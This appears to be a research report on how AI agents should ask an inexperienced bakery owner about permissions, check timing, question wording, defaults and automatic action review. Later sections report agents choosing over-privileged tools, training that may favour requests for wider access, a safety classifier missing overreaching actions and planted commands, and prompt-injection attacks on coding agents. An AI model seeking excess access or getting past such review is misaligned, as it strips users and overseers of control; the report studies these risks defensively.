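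Nobody has tested the full proposal, but parts of it are already in use. *OAuth 2.0 Incremental Authorization* (Denniss, 2020), a draft standard from Google, describes how apps can request permissions as they need them, because a single request for everything tends to grant too much. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services, works similarly. The agent's software should start with few permissions. If it attempts something they don't cover, the service refuses and names the permissions required, and the software can then request them. The protocol's security guidance recommends requesting closely related permissions together, so that the user doesn't get a string of separate requests.

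Two details of that guidance would worry the bakery owner. It treats read access as a low-risk starting point, which wouldn't keep her staff's sick notes private. And when a service doesn't specify which permissions it requires, the software requests every permission the service lists.

### Whether people decide better at the moment of need

In *Explanation Beats Context*, Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021) had 473 people try mock-up phone apps that requested a permission either at launch or when a feature needed it, with or without a reason. People granted 74% of requests made at launch without a reason, and 92% of requests made with a reason when the feature needed the permission. Later requests made people feel better informed when the app gave no reason, but timing made little difference when it gave one.

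This suggests that a helper can ask the owner its permission questions at the start if it explains each one. But the study measured how informed people felt, and the app was a mock-up, so a wrong decision had no consequences. When people were asked to recall an explanation, about half of their answers were unrelated to it.

Asking later also raised the odds of approval by 48%, whether or not the app gave a reason. That helps the developer, but not necessarily the user. An owner who wants her invoices finished would struggle to refuse the fifth small request, and the five together may give the agent access she would have refused on the first day. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes comparing grouped, explained requests with individual ones by measuring how often people approve malicious requests and how long they take to decide. Until someone runs that study,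 it seems prudent for each new request to list what the agent can already do.

### Spacing out the checks

An agent can also stop during the task to have its work checked. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise agents and found that seven disliked checking only at the end. People usually checked whether the result looked right, went back through the steps to find the first error, corrected it, and waited while the agent redid the rest. With more frequent checks, users spend more time confirming results but less time finding errors and waiting for steps to be redone. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time.

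Zhou and colleagues treat the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. If the user last checked step i and will next check step j, the expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m−1)]

The sum covers every step m at which the first error could occur, and V(j) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has verified step j. A program finds the best schedule by working backwards from the final step, which always has a check.

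In a test of the schedules, 48 people supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the schedules cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The saving was about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and 2% when the mistake came in the middle. When the mistake came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% longer.

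Six of each person's seven trials contained a planted mistake, so the saving would be smaller with a more reliable agent. Most participants also used language models at least weekly. The model includes only time and is based on the assumption that the agent can redo any step. That is true of sorting invoices but not of paying a fraudster. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's record, and the bakery's payments need them.

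The owner may need fewer checks for filing than the model's schedule would include. The model is based on the assumption that users don't know the task well and must review the steps from the beginning, but two experienced players of the cooking game went straight to the moments that looked wrong. The owner could probably do the same with a list of her own invoices.

### When to ask the bakery owner

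| Choice | When to ask | What supports this timing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to file invoices, prepare payments or pay | Start | Evidence: answers about goals lost value fastest in the online services tasks |
| Which messages the agent may read | Start | Argument: nobody can undo the reading of a sick note |
| How she can stop the agent, and whom it contacts if she doesn't reply | Start | Argument: both must be in place before the first problem |
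| Whether it may log in to the mill's website | First invoice that requires it | Argument: staged authorisation |
| The payment limit | Before the first payment | Mostly argument: a payment may be impossible to recall. The code repair results weakly favour an early answer |
| Whether to query a 4% rise in the price of butter | First real case | Argument: she may have no view until she sees one |
| How often to check the filing | Later, once the agent has a record | Indirect evidence: Zhou and colleagues' model schedules fewer checks for more accurate agents |
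| Whether regular suppliers' payments can go out without approval | Later, after a run of correct payments | Argument |

Even the entries marked as evidence come from other kinds of work, in which no real money moved. Trinh and colleagues' comparison of an agent with and without database access gives some general support for leaving questions until the first case, but it covered only one model and only database tasks.

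A user can safely put off a choice until the first case it affects only if the agent stops at that case and waits for a reply. Meanwhile, the agent can continue any work that doesn't depend on the answer. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents, allows this while keeping the action that needs consent on hold. If the first dairy bill arrives while the owner is baking, the agent can hold that one and keep filing the other bills.

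The agent may not need to interrupt her straight away either. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* counts four burdens: the delay to the task, the agent's own searching, the interruption when a question arrives, and the person's time in answering. If the agent sends a question at once and then finds the answer in an old email, it can withdraw the question so she needn't answer, but it has already interrupted her. If it holds a question about butter until the shop closes, it has the afternoon to look for the answer.

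The helper needs to set a date or an event for raising each choice left for later, because no problem will prompt it to ask. For example, it could plan at the start to ask about automatic payments once the owner has approved ten dairy bills in a row without changes.

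## Wording questions that an inexperienced user can answer without being steered

Once the owner has approved ten dairy bills in a row, the helper can raise the subject of automatic payments. It needs a question that she understands and that leaves the choice to her. "Enable autonomous settlement for trusted payees?" would mean nothing to her, while "Shall I stop bothering you with these?" is easy to understand but pushes her towards yes.

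### What makes a question answerable

The most detailed study of answerable questions comes from software repair. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) took 500 reports of software faults and had GPT-5 remove some of the information from each. GPT-5 and a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, then wrote clarifying questions. A question counted as answerable if its answer was missing from the shortened report but present in the original. Four traits were more common among the answerable questions:

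| Trait | Answerable | Unanswerable | A version for the bakery owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for evidence the user can share | "Share the stack trace" (a record of where a program failed) | "What is the middleware execution order?" | "Can you send me a delivery note you've corrected?" |
| Asks for a precise value | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" | "What was the largest bill you paid last month without checking it?" |
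| Asks for little | "Provide a 10-line script demonstrating this" | "Describe your entire architecture" | "What did you do with the mill's last bill?" |
| Concerns something the user can do or see | "Run pytest -v and share output" | "What would happen if you refactored?" | "Does your bank's app show payments that haven't gone out yet?" |

The differences between the two groups were small, and "answerable" here means only that someone had put the answer in a fault report. The traits still make sense for questions to the bakery owner, because each brings the question closer to something she has seen or done. Questions about permissions also need to describe a consequence, such as the agent reading her staff's sick notes, instead of naming a setting.

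A question that is easy to answer may still not be worth asking. A coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7% on 700 shortened reports. Vijayvargiya and colleagues estimated that details of the failure, such as error messages, contributed most to success, though the margins of error overlap. They also argue that the most important information is not what people most often leave out. However, the paper's table lists failure details as missing from 65% of unclear reports and the expected behaviour from 33%, while its text swaps the two figures. If the table is right, failure details are also what people most often leave out.

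They then trained a small model, Clariti, to write questions for a separate coding agent. Its reward was the average of four scores:

reward = ¼ × (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance)

The first two scores penalise questions that the report already answers and questions that are generic or repetitive. The third is the share of questions the user could answer, and the fourth gives more weight to the kinds of information that had mattered most. The table shows results on 250 tasks.

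| Source of questions | Tasks solved | Answerability (maximum 1) | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | – | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 0.339 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 0.369 | 5.1 |
| Clariti | 36.8% | 0.373 | 3.0 |
| Clariti without the answerability score | 24.4% | 0.341 | 2.5 |
| Clariti without the relevance score | 32.0% | 0.390 | 2.2 |
| None, but with the complete report | 41.6% | – | 0 |

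Clariti did about as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. When the researchers left answerability out of its training, nearly all the benefit disappeared. They attribute this to unanswerable questions cluttering the agent's instructions, but that can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5 nano's questions were no more answerable than this version's and helped more. The version with the most answerable questions also wasn't the most successful. Even the best models mostly asked things the user couldn't answer, although the user was played by GPT-5, which had the complete report.

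### Rewriting three technical questions

An agent could replace "Grant write scope to the mailbox?" with "After I've saved an invoice, may I move the email into a folder called Paid?" The owner can picture this, and she knows whether it would confuse her bookkeeper. But the permission may allow more than the question describes. If the email service combines moving with deleting, the agent has to add, "The same permission would let me delete emails," so that she knows what she is agreeing to.

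An agent could replace "Set the autonomous transaction limit" with "The dairy's bill is usually about $180. Would you want to see a bill like that before I pay it?" The user knows the supplier and the amount, so she can answer from experience. But her answer doesn't set a limit, because even if she doesn't need to see this bill, she may still want to see one for $400 from the dairy, or one for $180 from a chocolate maker she has never used. The $180 may also influence the limit she chooses. Asking about two or three more bills, with different suppliers and amounts, would help with both problems.

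Rewording a technical question in plain language can reveal that it is unnecessary. For example, "Select retry behaviour on timeout" could become "If the bank's website freezes after I press Pay, I may not know whether the money has gone. Should I check your account first, or just try again?" The plain version makes the risk of paying twice easier to see, but it is longer and covers only one kind of failure. It also has only one sensible answer, which suggests that the agent should state the rule instead of asking.

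### Choosing a format

Much recent work on interviewing users with language models builds on *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023). In that study, GPT-4 had five minutes to learn the preferences of each of 388 people, then predicted their decisions on new cases. The decisions were about which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked some participants open questions or yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for them to judge. Other participants wrote a description of their preferences or, in the task about articles, labelled existing articles.

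Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written descriptions in all three subjects, though the study was too small to confirm the difference for the moral question. Open questions worked particularly well for articles. For email addresses, the most technical subject, only the made-up examples reliably led to better predictions than knowing nothing about the person. People found examples and yes-or-no questions less demanding than writing a description.

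One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". The bakery owner might likewise say she never pays before delivery, then approve a deposit on Christmas boxes. That is one more reason to test her rules on sample invoices.

| Format | Example | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "How do you decide when to pay a bill?" | Habits she hasn't mentioned | She may give only the first thing that comes to mind |
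| Yes or no | "Should I ever pay before a delivery arrives?" | One clear choice | It leaves no room for exceptions |
| Fixed options | "If a price goes up, should I pay, ask you or query it?" | A few real alternatives | The right answer may be missing |
| Pair of examples | "Butter went up 2% and flour 9%. Which would you have queried?" | Preferences she can recognise but not state | Several rules could explain the same choice |
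| Draft to correct | "I'd pay the dairy on Fridays, once you've checked the delivery note. What should I change?" | Several choices at once | She may approve mistakes she doesn't notice |

Open questions let people use their own words, but the replies often lack detail. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses survey answers about how an AI model should behave. The answers averaged 40 words, and the researchers treat them as "top of mind" preferences, probably influenced by whatever people had recently come across.

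If a question offers only fixed options, the agent can end up recording its own wrong guess as the user's answer. *Ask Before You Optimize* (2026) compares a three-option question, where a simulated user had to pick the closest option even if none was right, with a version that added a fourth option for a free reply. Users should always have that fourth option, as well as "I don't know".

When the helper asks her to choose between pairs of examples, it has to infer her rule from her choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that estimates of one person's preferences from a short history of choices were hard to reproduce and did little to improve predictions. So after four pairs of invoices, the helper should tell her what rule it thinks she is following and let her correct it.

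Users like having a draft written for them, but an inexperienced user may not be able to check it. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues, 2026), 26 software students and professionals each wrote five wishes for a new programming tool, and GPT-4o rewrote them using information about that person's background. Participants generally found the revisions clearer, better reasoned and closer to what they meant. In 43% of the 130 cases, they reported that the revision had added something important they hadn't stated, and in 35%, that it had helped them understand their own wish.

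The ten experienced participants found errors in six of their 50 revisions, while the 16 less experienced ones found errors in one of their 80. Mircea and colleagues suggest that experienced people were better at noticing errors. GPT-4o may instead have made fewer mistakes for the less experienced participants, and that can't be ruled out because nobody else checked the revisions. The bakery owner would notice at once if a draft gave the wrong day for the dairy delivery, but she might not notice if it gave the agent access to every message in her mailbox.

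The best format also varies from person to person. For *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Participants could answer directly or ask for examples or an explanation, and all of them asked for help at least once. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. People needed help with different features, so a developer can't set the format of each question in advance. A developer could easily put "Show me an example" and "Explain this" under every question.

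Language models seldom offer such explanations unprompted. Saracay and colleagues tested five models as shopping assistants for simulated users, who could form some preferences only after getting an example or explanation. No model explained a technical feature without being asked, even though the instructions summarised the theory behind the test. With GPT-5.2 as the assistant, users ended up with the right item 57.0% of the time when questions alone could establish their preferences, and 27.7% when some features required an example or explanation.

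### Preferences that people form while answering

Someone who states a preference after an explanation may not have had it before. Psychologists have long argued that people often construct preferences as they answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed in 1971 that people may choose one gamble over another and yet put a higher price on the one they rejected. Slovic argued in 1995 that people build an answer from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time, rather than consulting a complete ranking of their preferences, and that the question partly determines which considerations seem relevant.

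The bakery owner could contradict herself in the same way, even if she answered every question sincerely. She might choose careful checking when asked whether that or prompt payment matters more. She might then set a payment limit of $1,000 when asked for one, and that limit would let nearly every bill through without her seeing it.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies this argument to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's judgements of the models' answers. If a person's choices reflect only the wording of the question, training on them teaches the model little about what the person values. But the paper also allows that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that it can be reasonable to act on it.

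An owner's weak preference is enough to decide whether the agent should query the price of butter, but not to let it pay suppliers she has never used. For a choice like that, the helper could ask her for a general rule and then present a specific case. If her answers conflict, it should show her the conflict and keep to the narrower permission until she resolves it. Because this adds a question, it makes sense only where a mistake would be serious.

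Li and colleagues tested whether an interview with GPT-4 changed people's preferences by comparing the later judgements of people it had interviewed with those of people who had written descriptions. They found no shift. That is reassuring, but a comparison of groups can miss changes in opposite directions, and no particular answer would have benefited GPT-4. The argument about constructed preferences is also weakest for established habits. For example, the owner was checking the dairy's delivery notes long before an agent asked her about them.

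### How questions influence answers

Framing is the choice of how to describe a given set of facts. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1981), 72% of people preferred a health programme certain to save 200 of 600 lives to a gamble with the same average result. When the programme was described as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. Similarly, an agent could request the same permission by asking "Shall I make sure your suppliers get paid on time?" or "Shall I send money from your account without showing you?" A fair question would include both effects.

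The wording of a question can also change the standard people judge by. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which people compared two paths through a task and only the question differed between groups. The researchers chose wordings they expected to shift the answers, such as "Which path reflects better decision-making?" and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" If a helper shows the owner two invoices and asks which one wasted her time, it will learn little about which one she should have checked.

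The order of the options can also steer the answer. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that ranking a whole list and choosing between pairs are unlikely to produce the same result, partly because people favour the first and last items. If the options are "always", "ask me" and "never", this bias works against the cautious compromise, "ask me", because it is in the middle. A developer can shuffle the options so that the bias evens out across many users, but each user still sees them in only one order.

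Designers are commonly advised to make one option stand out. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends listing the most likely option first and, where it makes sense, preselecting it so that people needn't read the rest. This is convenient for choosing a photo filter, but when the user is granting a permission, the unread options may include the one she would have wanted. The agent also can't tell from a single tap whether she chose the first option or just wanted to move on.

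Simply being asked questions can make people less careful about what follows. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people prepared plans for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone saw three plans, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by delivering the lock in two weeks when the deadline was one week. Those who had answered questions accepted more of the correct plans unchanged (76% against 61%), but also more of the faulty ones (52% against 39%).

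Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because these plans followed the participants' answers while the other group's plans used randomly chosen preferences. But people who had answered questions also spent less time reading, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81 for the other group. They correctly described 23% of the faults in the parts of a plan they had just answered questions about, compared with 37% of the faults elsewhere. After the owner answers a question about payments, the helper should show her exact requirement next to the payment rule it has written, since she may otherwise assume that the two match.

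### When an agent asks about its own powers

An agent that asks a user for access may have a conflict of interest because of its training, much like a person who asks for a company credit card. If developers reward the agent for completing tasks, wider access usually helps, because an agent that can read the whole mailbox will miss fewer invoices than one that can read messages from six suppliers. Training could then favour requests that users are likely to approve, even if nobody intended this.

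The evidence so far is about which tools agents choose, not how they word requests. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks with six tools each. Each tool could do the job, but three had more power than it required. Six models used one of these three in over 30% of tasks without first trying all the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in under 10%.

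Temporary errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool first in only five tasks, but in 35 it used one after trying two ordinary tools. Yang and colleagues suggest that failures lead a model to treat the ordinary tools as unreliable. That explanation doesn't require a bias towards power, but the agent would still be most likely to ask the bakery owner for more access just after the mill's website had failed twice, when she most wants the job finished.

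One remedy is to have the developer word the questions instead of the agent. In the setup described in Anthropic's developer guide, *Handle approvals and user input*, Claude writes both the clarifying questions and their multiple-choice answers. The developer's application only displays them, and has to ask any questions of its own separately. Even if a developer gives the model exact wording, the model may change it. *Structured Input Showdown*, a blogger's test of coding tools, found that Claude Code shortened long descriptions of the options and that Codex often reduced them to keywords. Such shortening could easily remove a warning about an option's disadvantages.

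Questions about permissions should therefore come from the application, in wording that a person has checked. The agent can fill in facts such as the supplier's name and the amount. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) similarly recommends that for approval requests during a task, the harness (the software around the model) should show its own reason for stopping before the agent's explanation, because the agent may give a calm reason for a dangerous command. Fixed wording won't fit every unusual case, but it doesn't depend on the agent to describe itself fairly.

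A developer could also have a second system ask the questions. Clariti shows that a separate model can write useful questions, but that model was rewarded partly for finding information that helped the agent succeed, so it could have the same bias. A second system needs a different goal, such as finding the narrowest access that will do the job, and its own information about the bakery.

Better information about each tool can reduce the number of requests. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated Yang and colleagues' tasks with eight models and added a label such as "administer, cost 9/10" to each tool's description. These labels reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while labels about response times did not reduce it. On most models, though, the labels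 mainly delayed use of the powerful tool until the ordinary ones had failed once. Combining the labels with an instruction to use as little power as possible worked best, raising the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted the labels, and the researchers refined their rating rules after checking a sample. An independent person then rated 150 of the tools and disagreed with the label about the type of power in 27 cases, considering the tool more powerful than labeled in 20 of them. If agents understate their own access in the same way, the owner will need a description of that access from someone else.

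The question can also include the case for refusing. If the agent asks for the owner's login to the mill's website and gives only the benefits, she may think that refusing means giving up on the mill's invoices. She needs to know what would happen instead: "If you say no, I'll ask the mill to email its bills, which may take a day longer." Zheng and colleagues gave every option in their questions a benefit and a downside, but they didn't compare this with one-sided options, so the size of the effect is unknown. Including the case for refusing adds only a sentence, but the agent shouldn't write that sentence, because it could make the case against its own request a weak one.

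### The case for recommending an answer

The owner wants help because she doesn't know how to set up an agent. If the helper lays out the options evenly and refuses to advise her, she still has to choose without knowing how, and she may just guess. As the calculations about unreliable answers showed, a guess is worth little. Most people would expect an accountant to recommend something. Complete neutrality is also impossible, because one option has to come first. Among Saracay and colleagues' participants, 15% of requests for examples and 25% of requests for explanations still didn't lead to a preference. People who still have no preference need advice or a safe default.

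This is a good argument for recommendations about file names or the layout of a weekly summary, where the agent knows more than the owner and has nothing to gain. It is much weaker when the recommended answer would give the agent more power. For access, spending and autonomy, a reasonable compromise is to recommend the narrowest option that still does the job, explain why, and preselect nothing.

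Recommending the more cautious option also steers the owner. The owner will have to approve some payments that didn't need checking, and an invoice from a new supplier may sit unread for a few days. But both problems are easier to fix than access that was too wide. For the mailbox, the question could be: "Should the agent read only emails from your six suppliers, or all your email? We suggest only the suppliers. You would have to add new suppliers yourself. With all your email, the agent would find new suppliers' bills, but it could also read letters from your bank and your staff's sick notes."

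## Choices settled without asking: defaults, predictions and automatic review

The owner might answer six questions about her invoices before she loses patience. If the helper found thirty open choices, the other twenty-four still have to be settled without asking her. The product's defaults settle some of them. The helper can settle others by taking the most cautious option that still gets the task done, or by predicting what she would decide. Choices that come up only during the work can go to a second AI model, which checks each action before the agent takes it.

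### What the product does when nobody chooses

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how much a product default can decide for users. At first it asked them to approve every command and file change, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls "purposefully conservative". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved nearly all of these requests, and in August 2026 the company switched most individual and team plans to automatic review. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, lists this "auto mode" as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor from version 2.1.283 onwards. Users and organisations can choose a different mode.

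| | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files in the project folder | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Editing files in the project folder | Asks the user | Goes ahead, apart from a few protected files |
| Running most commands, using the network | Asks the user | A second model reviews the action |
| Clarifying questions | No special instruction | The software nudges Claude to carry on without them |

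An invoice agent that worked like manual mode would ask the owner before each filing and each payment. One that worked like auto mode would file and pay unless the second model blocked the action. If either version treated her mailbox the way Claude Code treats a project folder, it would read her staff's sick notes without asking.

As the last row of the table shows, someone who accepts auto mode to stop approval requests also gets fewer questions about what she meant, which she may not have wanted. A product that ties these two choices together should at least tell the user about both.

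These defaults now affect non-programmers too. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same kinds of plan. The safety results it published with the original change cover only Claude Code.

### Cautious defaults and what they cost

A helper that doesn't know what the owner wants can choose the option that is easiest to correct later, such as preparing a payment without sending it. Anthropic documents a similar rule in auto mode. By default, Claude may delete jobs it created earlier in the same session but may not irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session began. This rule would also suit the bakery, where the invoice agent could delete a duplicate copy it had saved itself but not the supplier's original email.

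Other coding defaults are poorly suited to tasks outside programming. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that edits inside the project skip review because programmers can inspect them through version control, which keeps every earlier state of a file. A mailbox keeps no such history, so a developer who applied the same rule to email would allow changes that nobody could trace.

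Caution has a price too. Auto mode at first trusts only the project the user is working in, so it treats a company's other storage and code as outside territory and may block routine work until someone adds them to a list. A programmer notices a blocked command at once. The bakery owner may not notice what a cautious default has cost her:

| Cautious default | What it costs | How she would find out |
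|---|---|---|
| Read email only from six named suppliers | A new supplier's bill goes unread | A reminder from the supplier, perhaps with a late fee |
| Prepare payments but don't send them | She has to release each one | At once, because they pile up |
| Draft replies but don't send them | Queries about short deliveries go out late | When the mill says the time limit for complaints has passed |
| Stop after three months | Filing stops | Possibly not until her bookkeeper asks |

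The first row is the difficult case because an agent that can't see emails from other people can't tell her that it has missed an invoice among them. The helper therefore has to schedule a reminder when it sets the limit, such as a monthly question: "Have you started buying from anyone new?"

Some choices have no cautious option. If a doubtful bill is from her only flour supplier, holding the payment could do more harm than sending it. When every available default could do serious harm, the choice should be one of the six questions.

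### Predicting what the user would decide

The helper could also learn from the owner's earlier decisions, or from those of people like her. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 205 people in the United States. Participants imagined they were training a personal assistant and decided what data to share with it for 20 requests, such as retrieving tax details or booking travel. For each piece of data, they could choose "always share", "never share", or yes or no for that request only. In five of the requests, the assistant also asked for data it did not need.

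The researchers then built a system to predict the permanent answers. It combined two methods:

- **The person's own history.** A language model received some of the person's earlier decisions, along with their age group, education, experience with AI and attitude to privacy.
- **Similar people.** A second model looked for participants who had decided alike and predicted that they would go on doing so. The language model saw these predictions only when they were fairly certain.

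Together the two methods predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. How much the system knew about the person made a large difference:

| Earlier requests the system could learn from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% |

About 69% of the decisions in the data were "always share", so a system that shared everything would have been slightly more accurate than this one was without any history. But it would also have overridden every refusal, while the system without history overrode about 31% of them, so the predictions had some value that accuracy alone doesn't measure. Even with full history, the system would have shared 15.2% of the data that people wanted to withhold.

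Wu and colleagues propose that the system decide only when it is confident and leave the rest to the user. With a strict confidence threshold, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it decided only 25.9% of the cases. Out of 100 decisions, it would get one or two wrong and leave about 74 to the user. A looser threshold would leave fewer decisions to the user but lead to more mistakes. They suggest setting the threshold separately for each person or each area of life, and never predicting for data on which people disagree widely.

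The bakery's invoices fall mostly into the difficult areas. Accuracy was 81.5% for finance and only 59.1% for payment method details. In most of the payment errors, the system refused to share data that the person would have shared, which is inconvenient but fairly safe. The system also did badly with people who were relaxed in one area and strict in another. It was right only 49% of the time for a participant who willingly shared travel and health data but tended to refuse in finance and shopping. It would have the same trouble with a bakery owner who is relaxed about data on flour but very strict about data on her staff.

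The test was also easier than real use because it left out every answer that people had limited to a single occasion, which were more than half of the total. A person who chooses "yes, but ask me next time" is either undecided or wants to stay involved, and a system that predicts her next answer doesn't account for the second possibility.

Another problem with learning from people's choices is that they often choose badly. All but 3% of participants shared unnecessary data at least once. When they mistakenly believed a piece of data was needed, they shared it about 78% of the time. A system trained on such decisions can learn people's mistakes as well as their preferences.

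Prediction therefore seems best suited to deciding when to withhold permission. If the system predicts that the owner would refuse access to her payroll, it can withhold access without asking, and she can easily correct the decision. If it predicts that she would agree, it can use that prediction to draft a question for her, but it doesn't have her permission. This distinction hardly matters for folder names and the layout of summaries, so the agent can go ahead without asking.

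### Reviewing each action automatically

Defaults and predictions work on kinds of action that somebody foresaw. Automatic review can also deal with an action that nobody listed. In auto mode, each action goes through a fixed sequence, which Anthropic documents:

1. If the user has written a rule that allows, forbids or requires approval for the action, the rule normally decides.
2. Reading, and editing files in the project folder, mostly go ahead.
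3. A second model, called the classifier, reviews everything else.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives what the user wrote and the action the agent is about to take. The software removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier to approve the action. It also removes the contents of web pages and files, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. The classifier first runs a quick check that errs towards blocking, and reasons about the case at length only if that check flags a problem.

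The automatic reviewer's hardest task is to judge what the user has authorised. Anthropic instructs it to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program) doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them from a shared server. Under the same approach, the owner's "deals with" would not authorise a payment.

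Anthropic has published several error rates, some from its own tests and one from Apollo Research, a safety company that designed attacks to get past the classifier. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a separate stress test of 128 scenarios based on four routine jobs, such as cancelling a task or clearing out old files.

| What the test used | Harmful or overreaching actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
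|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents | – | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the request | 17% | – |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| Dangerous commands planted in 1,053 sessions | 11% | – |
| Apollo's attacks, after improvements | 7% | – |
| 253 actions in the stress test | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The 17% miss rate matters most for the bakery, because it was measured on real cases of an agent doing too much in an effort to help. It comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. If the invoice agent took 1,000 actions and 10 of them overreached, a classifier with the published rates would block eight of those 10 and let two through. It would also block about four harmless actions.

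The stress test's 81% is much higher partly because its designers varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do, whereas Anthropic collected its cases from ordinary work. The 81% is therefore not an estimate of the rate in everyday use. But the figures also imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier, because the software lets actions of those kinds through without review, so a better classifier would not have stopped them. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model and added rules, so the current rate may be lower.

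In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. It found apparent approval, such as an earlier yes to a similar action, and didn't check whether that approval covered the new action. This weakness is worrying for inexperienced users, whose requests are the most likely to be vague. Automatic review works best when the user has already set clear limits, so it can't replace the opening questions.

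Asking people for approval may be worse, however. When the planted commands appeared as ordinary approval requests, paid testers caught 13.6% of them, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers may have been careless because they were working on a test project and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Other coding tools have adopted the same idea. *Introducing "Approve for me" in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes a mode for Amazon's coding agent that applies the user's rules first and then has a model review whatever they don't cover. The model approves the action, blocks it, or asks the user if it can't decide. In a week of use inside Amazon, the software settled about 97% of the reviewed actions without asking and passed about 2% to the user. Amazon gives no error rates, so the figures don't show how often its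 decisions were right. The mode is off by default.

Sending doubtful cases to the user suits the bakery better than blocking them and letting the agent look for another route. If the mill really has changed its bank, the owner can confirm it with one phone call, while the agent could spend all afternoon trying alternatives.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex 19.03% of the time without review and 5.83% with it. Against Claude models, they succeeded 0.09% of the time without review and never with it, so most of the difference between the two products came from the models. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

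### What developers tell their models about asking and assuming

Before any reviewer sees an action, the agent has decided whether to ask the user or assume an answer. Developers try to shape that decision with published principles.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that when instructions leave something out, an agent should fill in the details itself "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". The October 2025 version of the spec gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all her files. To avoid this, the model should identify which actions depend on a guess about the user's intentions and ask "as appropriate".

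An agent should settle choices without asking only within the agreed scope of autonomy, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare to a consultant's contract. The scope also covers costs, and the user can agree to it implicitly. The agent should prefer reversible steps and disclose irreversible ones. The notes record later revisions of the spec, so the exact wording may have changed.

*Claude's Constitution*, as published in January 2026, focuses more on the drawbacks of waiting. Askell and Carlsmith advise Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. During long tasks, it should look for ways to avoid stopping, such as by asking someone a question while continuing other work, or by making its choices clear and reversible. They consider pausing most worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

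In practice the two companies would want much the same from the bakery's agent. It should choose the folder name, carry on filing, and stop before it pays anyone. They differ mainly in what makes an assumption acceptable. OpenAI looks for an agreement, while Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement of what the user wants. Neither approach settles whether the owner's "deals with" counts as implicit agreement to payment, and the aim of being helpful gives a model a reason to read it that way.

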